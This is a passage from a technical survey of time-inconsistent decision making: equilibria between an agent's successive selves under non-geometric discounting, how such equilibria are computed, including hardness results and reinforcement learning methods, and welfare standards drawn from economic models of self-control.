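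The self at a wants to continue if the self at b will stop, but the self at b wants to continue if the self at a will continue. Christensen and Lindensjö check all four ways of assigning a fixed action to each position and find that none is an equilibrium. Stopping with probability 1/5 at a and 3/5 at b is an equilibrium. There is also a deterministic equilibrium that repeats every four steps. At a, the person continues at the first two steps of the cycle and stops at the last two. At b, the person stops at the second and third steps and continues at the others. For example, the self at b continues at the first step because the self at a would continue at the second, which makes continuing worth 1.25 instead of 1.

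A program that looks for one fixed action in each state can fail to converge, even though the agent it models could follow a simple alternating rule. A modeller who reports that no equilibrium exists should therefore say which policies the search included.

### Equilibria that no finite game finds

The finite games in the waiting example lead to one deterministic equilibrium or the other, depending on T. In other problems, finite games miss some equilibria. *Conditional Optimal Stopping* (Nutz and Zhang, 2019) studies an agent that cares only about outcomes in which it still exists when it stops, such as a company that ignores what happens after bankruptcy. The probability of surviving changes over time, so the agent may abandon its plans even if it discounts geometrically.

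In one of their examples, a company can sell an asset at any step. At the normal price the asset brings 1, and at the high price it brings a little more, say 1.2. At each step that begins at the normal price, the company goes bankrupt, stays at the normal price or reaches the high price, each with probability 1/3. The discount factor is 0.9. At the high price, every self sells. At the normal price, what a self wants depends on its successors:

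- If they would sell at the normal price too, waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 + 1.2)/2 = 0.99 on average when the company survives, so it is better to sell now.
- If they would hold out for the high price, waiting is worth about 1.03, so it is better to hold out as well.

Both policies are equilibria, and holding out is better. But if the game has a last step, the company must sell then at whatever price it can get. The self one step earlier therefore sells at the normal price, and so does every self before that. Selling immediately is the only equilibrium of every finite game, so it is also the limit of these equilibria as the games get longer. Nutz and Zhang also find equilibria in which a self at the normal price decides whether to sell based on the past, for instance on whether the price was high at step 1.

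Saving problems can have many more equilibria. In 2003, Per Krusell and Anthony Smith studied a standard economic growth model with quasi-hyperbolic discounting and no last period. Benthall and Lujan (2026) note in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* that the game between selves has a continuum of equilibria, which complicates both theory and computation. Krusell and Smith found this even among policies under which consumption depends only on current wealth. How much a self wants to save depends on what its successors would do with different amounts, and many different expectations about this can be self-fulfilling. Two people with the same wealth and the same preferences, including their discount vectors, may therefore save different amounts.

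If policies can also depend on the past, selves can influence one another with threats. The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes people who control themselves with *personal rules*. They treat today's choice as a precedent, and resist temptation because they expect that giving in today would lead them to give in later too.

The harmful good from the example about refusing information shows how such a rule works. Consuming it gives a pleasure of 1 now and causes a harm of 1.5 at the next step. Let β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, and let the game have no last step. Today's self gains 1 − 0.45 × 1.5 = 0.325 from consuming today. As before, it dislikes later consumption. It values consumption n days from now at −0.175 × 0.9ⁿ, and consumption on every later day at −1.575 in total.

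In one equilibrium, every self consumes. Each gains 0.325 from its own consumption and cannot change what the others do, but consumption by every self is worth −1.25 to today's self. Another equilibrium is the rule "abstain as long as every earlier self has abstained, and otherwise consume". Keeping the rule is worth 0. A self that breaks it gains 0.325 from its own consumption but causes all later selves to consume, so it ends up with −1.25. The threat is credible because, after a breach, each later self expects its successors to consume and does best to consume too. With these values of β and the harm, the rule is an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.8.

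If the game has a last step, the rule fails. The last self consumes no matter what earlier selves did, so the self before it has nothing to lose by consuming, and the same is true of every earlier self. Every finite game therefore leads to the equilibrium in which every self consumes. A modeller who uses a long finite horizon to approximate an indefinite one has in effect assumed that personal rules do not work.

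In 2015, Douglas Bernheim, Debraj Ray and Sevin Yeltekin applied Ainslie's idea to saving. In their model, a quasi-hyperbolic person who cannot borrow freely may need a certain amount of wealth to keep a rule of saving. Above one level of wealth, some personal rule supports unlimited saving. Below another, no rule prevents the person from using up all their savings, because a poor person has too little to lose by breaking one. These rules depend on more than current wealth, so a modeller who considers only policies based on current wealth will not find this effect.

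### Which equilibrium the selves would play

Lattimore and Hutter found surprisingly little research on how the selves might choose an equilibrium. For the waiting example, they suggest that self 1 can choose because it moves first. It would choose the equilibrium in which it waits and self 2 stops, which gives the agent 2/3.

But self 1's waiting does not oblige self 2 to stop. If self 2 expects self 3 to stop, it will wait as well, and self 1 will get nothing. Even if self 2 took self 1's waiting as an announcement of the second equilibrium, it could wait too, and so announce the equilibrium in which self 3 stops, which is worth 3/4 to it instead of 2/3. Self 3 could then do the same, and if every self did, the agent would wait forever, like the naive agent. Self 1 can choose the equilibrium only if its successors commit to not choosing again, and the game includes no such commitment.

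Geir Asheim proposed a stricter requirement, *revision-proofness*, in 1997. He considered revisions that involve later selves as well as changes to a single self's action, since a person who reconsiders a plan can reconsider all the rest of it.

In the waiting example, both deterministic equilibria are open to such a revision. Suppose self t is due to stop. If it waited and self t + 1 stopped, self t would get (t + 1)/(t + 2) instead of t/(t + 1), self t + 1 would get the same amount instead of nothing, and no later self would lose, because the agent stops before its turn either way. But the new plan can be revised in the same way one step later, so a modeller who applies this kind of test has to decide whether a revision counts if later selves would want to revise it again.

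Narayana Kocherlakota's *reconsideration-proofness* (1996) applies when every self faces the same situation. It selects the best equilibrium among those that give the self about to move the same value after every history. If some histories led to a worse value than others, a self at one of those histories could disregard the past and start the better plan.

The personal rule described above fails this test. After one self breaks it, the next self gets −1.25, although it could get 0 if every self forgave the lapse and returned to abstaining. But if selves always forgave, lapses would bring no penalty and the rule would not deter them.

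A milder punishment avoids this problem. Suppose that after a lapse the next self consumes too, and the relapse then continues from each day to the next with probability 13/18 (about 0.72), depending on a random event that all the selves can observe. When the relapse ends, everyone abstains again. A self in the middle of a relapse gains 0.325 from its own consumption and expects to lose 0.325 from later days of the relapse. Its value is therefore 0, the same as if everyone abstained, so it has no reason to call off the relapse. It would not gain by abstaining alone either, if that did not shorten the relapse. The self considering the first lapse would also gain 0.325, but it would lose 0.45 because the next self is certain to consume, so it abstains.

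Every self now has a value of 0 after every history. No equilibrium with equal values can do better, because a self that abstains cannot get more than 0, and if all of them consume, each gets −1.25. Abstaining therefore passes Kocherlakota's test, but the original threat to consume forever does not. The test cannot settle the waiting example, because the reward there grows with each step, so no two selves face the same situation.

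## Computing an equilibrium

Lattimore and Hutter proved that an endless game has an equilibrium, but their proof gives no procedure for finding one. Gan and colleagues give one for a narrower model. Their environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, self t discounts geometrically with its own factor g(t), and the factors converge to a limit as t grows. Unless the limit is one of a few exceptional values, all selves from some date T onwards can use the same stationary policy, and backward induction from T then gives the policies of the earlier selves.

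### Why behaviour settles

An agent with a constant discount factor γ always has a best stationary policy, and which policy is best depends on γ. Gan and colleagues call a factor *degenerate* if two policies are both best at that factor but differ in value at another. In a choice between 100 now and 110 at the next step, the only degenerate factor is 100/110, or about 0.909.

A given problem has only finitely many degenerate discount factors. It has finitely many stationary policies, and each policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor γ, so two policies can tie at only finitely many values of γ unless they tie at every value.

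The best policy stays the same between neighbouring degenerate discount factors. If we raise the factor until another policy replaces the best one, both policies are best at the boundary because values change continuously with the factor, so the boundary is degenerate.

If the limit of the selves' factors is not degenerate, then from some date T onwards all the factors lie between the same two neighbouring degenerate factors. Every self from T onwards would therefore choose the same policy if it controlled the whole future. If they all follow that policy, none of them can gain by changing its own action. The selves before T then choose by backward induction, each using its own factor to value what happens from T onwards. The limit can also be 1, because there are only finitely many degenerate factors below 1, so some interval just below 1 contains none of them.

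### A worked example

In the example where self 0 has a factor of 0.1 and all later selves have 0.8, call the starting state A and the other two B and C. Gan and colleagues give these rewards:

- From A, the agent gets 4 for staying, 0 for moving to B and 4 for moving to C.
- From B, it can only return to A, which pays 10.
- In C, it stays forever and gets 3 at every step.

Starting in A, an agent with a constant factor γ values staying at 4/(1 − γ), alternating between A and B at 10γ/(1 − γ²), and moving to C at 4 + 3γ/(1 − γ). Staying is better than moving to C at every factor above 0, and alternating overtakes staying at γ = 2/3. The degenerate factors are therefore 2/3 and 0. (At 0, only the immediate reward counts, so staying and moving to C tie.)

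All factors from step 1 onwards are 0.8, which is above 2/3, so T = 1 and the later selves alternate. Self 0 values their behaviour with its own factor of 0.1:

| Self 0's action in A | Immediate reward | Value of the next state, seen from step 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 4 | 1.01 | 4 + 0.1 × 1.01 ≈ 4.10 |
| Move to B | 0 | 10.10 | 0.1 × 10.10 ≈ 1.01 |
| Move to C | 4 | 3.33 | 4 + 0.1 × 3.33 ≈ 4.33 |

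Self 0 moves to C, but the result changes if the discount factors rise gradually. For example, g(t) = 0.8 − 0.7/2ᵗ gives 0.1, 0.45, 0.625 and 0.7125 for the first four steps. The factors pass 2/3 at step 3, so T = 3. Self 2 values staying in A at 10.41 and moving to B at 10.26, so it stays, as does self 1. Self 0 now values staying at 4.44 and moving to C at 4.33, so it stays too. Its own factor and the limit are the same as before, but it can now rely on the next two selves to stay.

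The same example shows a gap in the published proof that the best policy cannot change between degenerate factors. The proof finds a factor at which the old and new best policies tie and treats that factor as degenerate, but a third policy may be better than both there. In the example, moving to C and alternating tie at a factor of about 0.53, where staying is better than either. The boundary argument above avoids this problem.

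### Approximate equilibria

If the limit is degenerate, behaviour may never settle. Suppose the agent will get a single choice, at some unpredictable step, between 100 immediately and 110 one step later. Self t chooses the 110 if its discount factor is above 100/110. If the factors approach 100/110 from alternating sides, the choice changes at every step, and no finite table can list the choices for all dates.

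But the choice also matters less as a self's factor approaches 100/110. Once the factor is within 0.009 of that value, the wrong choice lowers the self's payoff by less than 1. Gan and colleagues define an *ε-equilibrium*, in which no self can gain more than ε by changing its own action in any state. They prove that one exists whenever the factors converge, even to a degenerate limit. To find one, a program chooses T so late that the factors hardly change afterwards, solves the ordinary problem with the constant factor g(T), and gives that policy to all selves from T onwards. It then computes the choices of the selves before T by exact backward induction.

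How late T must be depends on how much a policy's value can change with the factor. Let M be the largest reward in absolute size, and let γ be the larger of two factors γ and γ′. Gan and colleagues bound the change in value by

2M · (number of states) · (γ − γ′) / ((1 − γ)³(1 − γ′)).

A simpler argument gives a smaller bound. Moving from γ′ to γ changes the weight on a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ − γ′ⁿ. These changes sum to (γ − γ′)/((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)) over all n, so the value changes by at most M times this sum.

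The improvement matters if the factors converge slowly. Suppose g(t) = 0.8 − 0.7/(t + 1) in the example with states A, B and C, and the modeller wants ε = 0.1. The published bound requires a T of about 525,000, and the simpler one about 3,500. Computation grows with T², so the published bound requires more than 20,000 times as much of it.

Even 3,500 is far more than this example needs, because the factors pass 2/3 at step 5 and behaviour has settled by then. Finding every degenerate factor is impractical in a larger model, since 20 states with two actions each allow more than a million policies. A modeller can instead solve the ordinary problem at g(T) and find the smallest margin by which a chosen action beats an alternative. If all rewards lie between 0 and M and this margin exceeds the simpler bound for every later factor, the resulting policy is an exact equilibrium from T onwards. With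 g(t) = 0.8 − 0.7/2ᵗ, this test first succeeds at T = 9.

An approximate equilibrium can differ greatly from every exact one. In the near-tie described earlier, where self 2's weight on step 3 is 1.999, self 1 stops and gets 8 in the exact equilibrium. But self 2 would lose only 0.003 by waiting, so the plan in which self 1 continues and self 2 waits is an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.003, and self 1 gets 9 under it.

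The size of ε also depends on the arbitrary scale of the weights. Multiplying self 2's weights by 1,000 turns the loss of 0.003 into a loss of 3. In Gan and colleagues' model, every self gives the present step a weight of 1, so ε is measured in units of immediate reward. A modeller with arbitrary discount vectors has to choose a common scale first.

### How hard the exact problem is

Backward induction becomes slow if T is very distant, and Gan and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general. Deciding whether some equilibrium begins with a given action is *EXPTIME-hard*, meaning a computer can efficiently translate any problem solvable in exponential time into a question of this kind. The result holds even if every self up to T has the same factor γ and every later self has a factor of 0.

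The proof starts with an ordinary agent that has to plan for a fixed number of steps. Gan and colleagues add a bait to every state: an action with a larger reward than the agent could collect in any other way. The next step brings a penalty that is twice as large as this reward, even after discounting by γ, and then all rewards end. A self with a factor of 0 ignores the penalty and takes the bait, while a self with a factor of γ never does. The game therefore ends just after T whatever the earlier selves do, and they face the original planning problem. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues had already proved in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) that this problem is EXPTIME-complete.

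The selves who have to plan, those up to T, all agree, so the difficulty does not come from conflict between them. The later selves serve only to end the game. A single time-consistent agent with a distant deadline faces the same difficulty, whereas an agent with a constant discount factor and no deadline can find its best policy in polynomial time.

The result depends on writing T in binary. Complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the input, and a date of one million has only 20 binary digits. Each extra digit roughly doubles the date, so the running time of a method that works through every step grows exponentially with the number of digits. If T were written as T strokes instead, the input would be as long as the horizon, and backward induction would take polynomial time. The theorem is no obstacle to solving a model with a thousand steps and a moderate number of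 states.

The EXPTIME-hardness theorem rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without relying on an unproved conjecture. The time hierarchy theorem of 1965 shows that some problems solvable in exponential time have no polynomial-time algorithm, so no EXPTIME-hard problem has one. NP-hardness would rule one out only if P differs from NP, which nobody has proved. Balaji and colleagues translate a computation of exponential length into a planning problem by storing the computer's memory in the digits of the agent's values. These numbers can become exponentially long, and the best first action may depend on a tiny difference between them.

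Such differences stop mattering if the modeller accepts an approximate equilibrium. For the discount factors used in the hardness proof, an approximate equilibrium is easy to find unless γ is extremely close to 1. The selves up to T agree, so those far from T can follow the best policy for an infinite horizon, and only the last ones before T need exact backward induction. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, backward induction over the last 73 steps is enough, however distant T is. Gan and colleagues' general time bound for approximate equilibria is exponential in this case, though.

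### Improving a guess repeatedly

Another approach starts with a guessed policy. In each round, a program computes every self's best response to the current policy of all later selves, and these responses become the new policy. A policy that no longer changes is an equilibrium. In a game with T steps and no ties, the policy reaches equilibrium in at most T rounds, because the last self's action is correct after one round, the action of the self before it after two, and so on. In an endless game, the policy may keep changing forever.

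Cao and Wang analyse a version with an *entropy bonus*, the small bonus for randomness described earlier. Entropy measures how evenly a self spreads its probability over the actions, and λ sets the size of the bonus. In each self's best response, an action's probability is proportional to e^(value/λ), so an action whose value is higher than another's by λ is about 2.7 times as likely.

They assume that the discount weights are an average of geometric ones with factors no larger than ρ. Each round then multiplies the distance from the equilibrium with the bonus by at most

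θ = ρC₁ / (λ(1 − ρC₀)),

where C₀ and C₁ are constants that depend on the problem. If discounting is strong enough, meaning that ρ is small enough for ρC₀ and θ to be below 1, the error shrinks exponentially. After n rounds, the policy is an ε-equilibrium of the original problem, without the bonus, for an ε of at most

C · [λ(1 + |ln λ|) + θⁿ⁻¹ · (initial error)],

where C is another constant. (If there are infinitely many states, the permitted gain may grow with the state.) More rounds reduce only the part that contains θ. A smaller λ reduces the other part but increases θ, so for a given ρ the modeller cannot make λ arbitrarily small and keep the guarantee.

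The iteration converges exponentially in a numerical example with six states, λ = 2.5 and a weight on rewards k steps ahead that is the average of 0.85ᵏ and 0.10ᵏ. Cao and Wang also give an example in which it does not converge. An agent in a bad state loses 2 at every step. It chooses the probability a of moving to a state with zero reward, and the attempt reduces its reward by a further 4a. The weight on a reward k steps ahead is the average of 0.99ᵏ and 0.01ᵏ, so it drops to one half after one step and falls very slowly after that. The bonus is small, with λ = 0.01.

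Let x be the value that today's self puts on still being in the bad state tomorrow. Leaving carries a penalty of 4, so it is worthwhile if x is below −4. Starting from a guess of 0, the iteration gives x = −81.7, then −3.04, and soon alternates between about −50.7 and −3.04. When later selves hardly ever leave, x is about −50.7, so today's self almost certainly leaves. The next round applies that response to every self at once, which raises x to about −3.04, and today's self then hardly tries to leave. Applying this new response to every self returns x to about −50.7.

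The problem with the bonus has a single stationary equilibrium, at x ≈ −3.998, in which the agent leaves with an average probability of about 0.485 per step. Replacing x with the newly calculated value each round fails even from a nearby start, because close to the equilibrium each round multiplies the error by more than ten and reverses its sign. If the program instead moves x only 3 per cent of the way to the new value each round, it gets from 0 to −3.998 in about a dozen rounds. The right percentage depends on the problem, so a modeller may have to try several.

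### What learning algorithms compute

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its policy using the rewards it receives or simulates. Several reinforcement learning algorithms allow non-geometric discounting, but many do not search for an equilibrium.

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, interpret the discount function S(t) as the probability that rewards are still available at time t. At time t, their agent weights a reward at a later time τ by S(τ)/S(t). Each self's weights are therefore the first self's weights multiplied by a number that depends only on t, which is the condition for time-consistency. Their algorithm therefore approximates the precommitted policy of an agent whose first discount vector is S.

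This is the right policy if discounting reflects a real but uncertain risk that rewards will end. An agent that has survived a long time should conclude that the risk is probably low and become more patient. One of the hyperbolic functions in their family, S(t) = 1/(1 + t)², is the power discounting described earlier with β = 2, counted from step 0. But if S describes an impatience that restarts at every step, later selves will not want to carry out the policy.

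Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, built an agent that approximates hyperbolic discounting with standard learning methods. They also found that learning values for many horizons at once often improved on a strong existing agent, whatever discounting it used. *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* objects that this algorithm and that of Schultheis and colleagues compute policies that later selves would abandon. Cao and Wang describe both algorithms as intended to find precommitted policies.

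That description does not quite fit the algorithm of Fedus and colleagues. According to Schultheis and colleagues, it solves the problem for many geometric factors and combines the results into a policy that does not change with time. A precommitted hyperbolic policy, however, generally depends on the date. If each factor gets its own best policy, the combined value may not be the value of any possible plan. Suppose the discount weight at step n is the average of 0.95ⁿ and 0.75ⁿ, and the agent can have 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. The better choice is the 110 under the factor 0.95, where it is worth 89.6, and the 100 under 0.75, where it is worth 42.2. The average of these two values is 65.9, but by the averaged weights the 100 is worth only 64.0 and the 110 only 62.2. An agent that relied on the combined value would turn down an immediate 65 for a future worth at most 64.

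In *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, Lesmana and Pun (2021) aim to find the equilibrium. Ordinary policy iteration assumes that improving a later action also benefits earlier selves, which is false if the selves disagree. Their *backward policy iteration* works from the last self to the first and evaluates each action by the criterion of the self who takes it. It measures progress in the same order, so a gain for a later self counts as progress even if an earlier self loses by it. They prove that the method stops after finitely many rounds at a subgame-perfect policy. They also derive learning algorithms from it and test them on an investment problem in which the agent cares about the variance of its wealth.

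The method needs a finite horizon. In the three-step example, it would learn to stop, while an algorithm that used self 1's vector throughout would learn to continue and wait. Lesmana and Pun mention the difficulty of computing precommitted policies as one reason to prefer equilibria. This is a good reason when the inconsistency comes from a concern with variance, but not when it comes from discounting alone, because ordinary dynamic programming with self 1's vector can then find the precommitted policy.

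### Checking a finished policy

A modeller can check a policy from any of these methods without knowing how the program found it. For every self k and every state in which it might have to act:

1. Calculate the expected reward sequence if self k follows the policy and all later selves do too.
2. Do the same for each other action that self k could take, leaving the later selves' policy unchanged.
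3. Weight all these sequences by self k's own discount vector and note the most that self k could gain by switching.

The largest gain over all selves and states is the smallest ε for which the policy is an ε-equilibrium. If this gain is zero, the policy is an exact equilibrium. The table shows the results of this check for several policies, computed without the entropy bonus.

| Policy | Largest gain | Self who gains |
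|---|---|---|
| Three steps: continue, then wait | 3 | Self 2, by taking the 3 |
| Three steps: stop, but take the 3 if self 1 continues | 0 | None |
| States A, B and C, factors 0.1 and then 0.8: self 0 stays, later selves alternate | 0.23 | Self 0, by moving to C |
| Bad state: leave almost for certain | 1.0 | Any self, by not trying to leave |
| Bad state: hardly ever leave | 45 | Any self, by leaving |
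| Bad state: leave with average probability 0.485 | 0.001 | Any self, by not trying to leave |

The check should recalculate the reward sequences rather than reuse the solver's stored values, which may contain the same mistake as the policy. If the policy comes from a learning algorithm, the modeller can estimate the sequences by simulation. Each simulation starts the environment in the chosen state at step k, forces one action, and lets the policy choose the rest. The simulations must include states that the policy never visits, because the algorithm has had little training there.

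In an endless game, the modeller cannot test every self separately. One test per state covers all the selves if the weights slide, the environment works the same way at every step, and the policy is stationary. If the factors converge, the margin test described above can cover all selves from T onwards. In both cases the program has to cut off the reward sequences at some point, so it should add to ε the most the missing rewards could be worth to the self being tested.

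## Judging the result: whose utility counts, and rival models

A policy can pass the equilibrium check and still be worse for every self than another policy. In the three-step example, self 1 stops, but continuing and then waiting would be worth 9 instead of 8 to self 1 and 6 instead of 0 to self 2.

These figures for self 2 leave out the reward at step 1, which is 4 if self 1 stops and 1 if it continues. Self 2's weight on that past reward affects this comparison but never its choice. If the weight is s, self 2 values the equilibrium outcome at 4s and the other outcome at s + 6, so it prefers the second only if s is below 2. If self 2 weighted the past reward as heavily as its present one, s would be 3, and it would prefer that self 1 stop.

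To claim that every self loses, a modeller has to choose how much weight each self gives to past consumption. These weights play no part in solving the game, and no choice within it can reveal them. Modellers usually set them to zero. Rasmusen (2012), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, notes that the economists Caplin and Leahy instead assume that people care about past consumption and discount it, as they do future consumption.

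In other problems the conclusion is more robust. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, states a general result for hyperbolic discounters who divide a fixed stock: there is a plan, with less consumption at every date but the last, that every self prefers to the sophisticated plan. The same is true for quasi-hyperbolic weights in the three-period cake problem with β = 0.5, δ = 1 and log utility. The sophisticated selves eat 50, 33 and 17 per cent of the cake. All three would prefer shares of 45, 32 and 23 per cent, even if each counted past consumption as fully as present consumption. They cannot reach this division without a commitment device, because self 2 would eat two-thirds of the remaining 55 per cent, or about 37 per cent of the cake, instead of 32.

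### Whose weights should count

An economist can usually take a single consistent agent's choices as evidence of what is good for it. A sophisticated agent's choices, however, do not fit any one ranking of outcomes. In the three-step example, it stops when all three outcomes are possible, but continues and waits if we remove the option of taking the 3, so removing an outcome it did not choose changes its choice between the other two. Shefrin attributes an example with this structure to Peter Hammond, who published it in 1976.

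Strotz had already doubted that such an agent's wishes could guide an outsider. In his family of brothers, each head would divide the estate's income differently, so an outsider who wants to respect the family's wishes must decide which brother to listen to. He concluded that consumer sovereignty, the principle that people should judge for themselves what they consume, "has no meaning" here, because comparing selves raises the same problems as comparing people. He asked whether a man should be allowed to sell himself into bondage for an immediate pleasure, and who should prevail when the maker of an irrevocable trust tries to revoke it. He thought these ethical questions might have no answer.

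Economists have nevertheless proposed several standards, which give different answers even for the cake. The table compares three divisions with the equilibrium, counting only what each self has yet to eat.

| Shares of the cake | Why choose it | Self 1 | Self 2 | Self 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | Best by the first self's weights | better off | worse off | better off |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | Best by long-run weights, with β = 1 | worse off | better off | better off |
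| 45%, 32%, 23% | An improvement for every self | better off | better off | better off |

**The first self's vector.** This standard values every outcome as the first self does, so the precommitted policy is best. It extends the usual method for consistent agents, and it is attractive when people judge best in advance. Rasmusen thinks he would decide more wisely about smoking if he had to decide a year before he could start. But he also imagines someone who commits to climbing Mount Everest without oxygen next year so they can boast about it at a party tonight. Critics call the standard a "dictatorship of the present". The best outcome under it also depends on where the model starts. If we begin the three-step example at step 2, self 2 becomes the first self, and the best outcome changes from waiting to taking the 3.

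Strotz's practical suggestion avoids the worst of this problem. He would let people bind themselves as long as the binding period began a couple of years later, because Mr Smith is probably as good a judge as anyone of how to weigh the claims of Mr Smith in 1960 against those of Mr Smith in 1970. With quasi-hyperbolic weights, a self that chose one step before the cake arrived would apply β to all three periods, so it would prefer equal shares, which are also best by the long-run standard.

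Judging the result by a **long-run vector** removes the extra weight on the present and treats present bias as a mistake. Rasmusen quotes Bernheim and Rangel's comparison with American visitors to London, who sometimes look the wrong way before stepping into the road. Nobody infers that they want to be hit by a truck. A more technical argument comes from Christopher Harris and David Laibson, who studied the case in which the present shrinks to an instant. What a self consumes in that instant adds almost nothing to its total value, and all later utility carries the same factor β. Every self therefore ranks whole plans by the long-run weights, although at each instant it still consumes too much by that standard.

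With longer steps, the selves do not all accept those weights, as the table shows. Someone also has to decide which preferences count as mistakes. A general discount matrix has no β to set to 1. Even with the simple hyperbolic function 1/(1 + n) for a delay of n years, the annual discount rate falls from 100 per cent at the start to about 9 per cent after ten years, and the function gives no basis for choosing the correct one. Giving every date the same weight, as Frank Ramsey proposed in 1928, avoids that choice, but Strotz objected that equal weights are meaningless if a limited stock has to last for endless generations.

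**Improvement for every self** is the Pareto criterion applied within one person. It is the hardest of the three to object to, since nobody has to decide which self matters more. It can justify intervention in cases such as when self 1 saves nothing because self 2 would spend any savings, and both would gain if someone restricted self 2. But it leaves most outcomes unranked. For example, it cannot rank the equilibrium against either of the first two divisions in the table. It also gives each self a veto, so a model with shorter time steps has more vetoes.

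Rasmusen proposes asking whether the selves who gain could compensate those who lose. He imagines a future self who would pay $20,000 to stop a vice that an earlier self values at $5,000. This standard ranks more outcomes, but payments between selves are odd. An earlier self also cares about what a later one consumes, so it may not want the later one's money.

Rasmusen also shows that selves can harm one another even if the agent discounts geometrically. Suppose smoking gives 1 unit of pleasure now and 1.5 units of harm at the next step, and the discount factor is 0.5. Self 1 smokes, for a net value of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and earlier selves agree that it should. Self 2 loses 1.5. If self 1 did not smoke and received 1 unit of self 2's consumption instead, self 1 would gain 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and self 2 would lose only 1, so both would be better off. This works only if the person cannot borrow, because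 someone who could borrow freely would already have moved that consumption forward. A time-consistent matrix therefore removes conflict about what to do next, but later selves can still be unhappy with what earlier selves did.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, reject both the first self's standard and the requirement that every self gain. The first self's standard can justify a cigarette tax that smokers would vote against, for the benefit of a past self "who is long dead". Requiring every self to gain can block a policy that the person wants. Gul and Pesendorfer argue that both problems come from dividing the person into separate selves.

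### One agent who pays to resist temptation

Gul and Pesendorfer's *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001) instead gives the agent one set of preferences that never changes and that covers the options available as well as the option chosen. It starts with someone who in the morning prefers a vegetarian lunch but at noon will crave a hamburger. The person chooses a menu, which is a set of meals, in the morning and a meal from that menu at noon.

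Their central assumption is *set betweenness*: if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B. Extra options can therefore hurt, but only through the most tempting one. Together with standard axioms of expected utility, this implies that the value of a menu A is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where each maximum is taken over all the meals in A. The function u gives the value of a meal when it is the only one available, and v measures how tempting it is. At noon the person chooses the meal with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the difference in v between the most tempting meal and the chosen one.

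Let u be 5 for the vegetarian meal and 2 for the hamburger, and let v be 0 for the vegetarian meal and 2 for the hamburger. A menu with only the vegetarian meal is worth 5. With both meals available, the person chooses the vegetarian one, because 5 + 0 exceeds 2 + 2, but the menu is worth 5 − 2 = 3. The person would sacrifice up to 2 units of utility to remove a hamburger they would not eat. If the hamburger's v were 4, they would eat it, and the menu would be worth 2.

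The main difference between the two models is that a self in the game would pay nothing to remove the hamburger if it were certain its successor would choose the vegetarian meal. Many other choices fit both models, because if resisting temptation is hard enough, Gul and Pesendorfer's agent always gives in and behaves like a sophisticated agent in any finite problem without chance.

The three-step example shows where the models differ. Suppose the agent weights rewards by self 1's vector, (2, 1, 2), but at step 2 is also tempted by immediate reward, with v equal to 5 times that reward. At step 2 it weights the two remaining rewards by 1 + 5 = 6 and 2. These weights are twice self 2's vector, (3, 1), so the agent makes the same choices as self 2. Now suppose there is a fine at step 2 for taking the 3.

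| Fine | Action at step 2 | Value of continuing in the game | Value of continuing with temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Take the 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | Take the 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | Wait | 9 | 6.5 |
| 2 or more | Wait | 9 | 9 |

With a fine of 1.5, both agents would wait at the later choice. Taking the 3 would still bring 1.5 immediately, compared with 1 from waiting, so the tempted agent would incur a self-control cost of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 by waiting. That cost makes continuing worth less to it than the 8 it gets from stopping, so it stops, while self 1 in the game continues. The tempted agent continues only if the fine is above 1.8. A modeller who assumes the game may therefore set a fine that changes the later choice but is too small to change the earlier one.

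The temptation model also gives the agent a best fine, whereas self 1 had none in the game when free to choose its size. If each unit of fine reduces value by 0.4, the tempted agent's best fine is exactly 2, which makes continuing worth 8.2. The value of continuing changes smoothly with the fine in this model, but in the game it jumps when the fine passes 1. *Self-Control and the Theory of Consumption* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2002) extends the model to problems with no final period. Each problem has a single value, which standard dynamic programming can find, so there is no need to ask which equilibrium the selves would play.

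Gul and Pesendorfer treat the agent as better off with whatever it chooses, so any claim that a policy would help the agent is also a prediction that the agent would choose it. But the choice may depend on when the agent is asked. A smoker may accept a tax that begins next year and refuse one that begins today, and Gul and Pesendorfer count both choices as correct because the two situations involve different temptations. Someone who believes that craving distorts judgement will give more weight to the smoker's choice about next year's tax.

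Gul and Pesendorfer also argue that removing an option is never a clear improvement in Strotz's model, because some self always loses. This is true if the first self only chooses the menu. But in the three-step example, removing the option to take the 3 also changes what self 1 does, and both selves gain if s is below 2.

### A long-run self and many short-run selves

Dual-self models also describe a conflict inside the person, but between selves that exist at the same moment. Thaler and Shefrin's *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1977) treats the person as an organisation and applies the theory of how an owner controls employees. In the published version of 1981, a far-sighted "planner" tries to control a series of "doers", which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) describes as myopic. Strotz's agent can restrict later selves only by changing their environment, whereas the planner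 is still present when the doer acts and can use willpower.

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, made this precise. Each step has two phases. First the long-run self can change what the short-run self wants, at a cost in utility to both. Then the short-run self, who cares only about the present step, chooses the action. The cost of an action is the smallest loss of utility that makes the short-run self willing to choose it. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the equilibria are the same as the solutions to an ordinary problem with one decision-maker, who maximises the discounted sum of

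present utility − cost of self-control.

This agent has only one value function to compute, and in their applications the solution is almost always unique. If the cost is proportional to the present utility the agent gives up, the model is a special case of Gul and Pesendorfer's, and the example with the fine has the same result.

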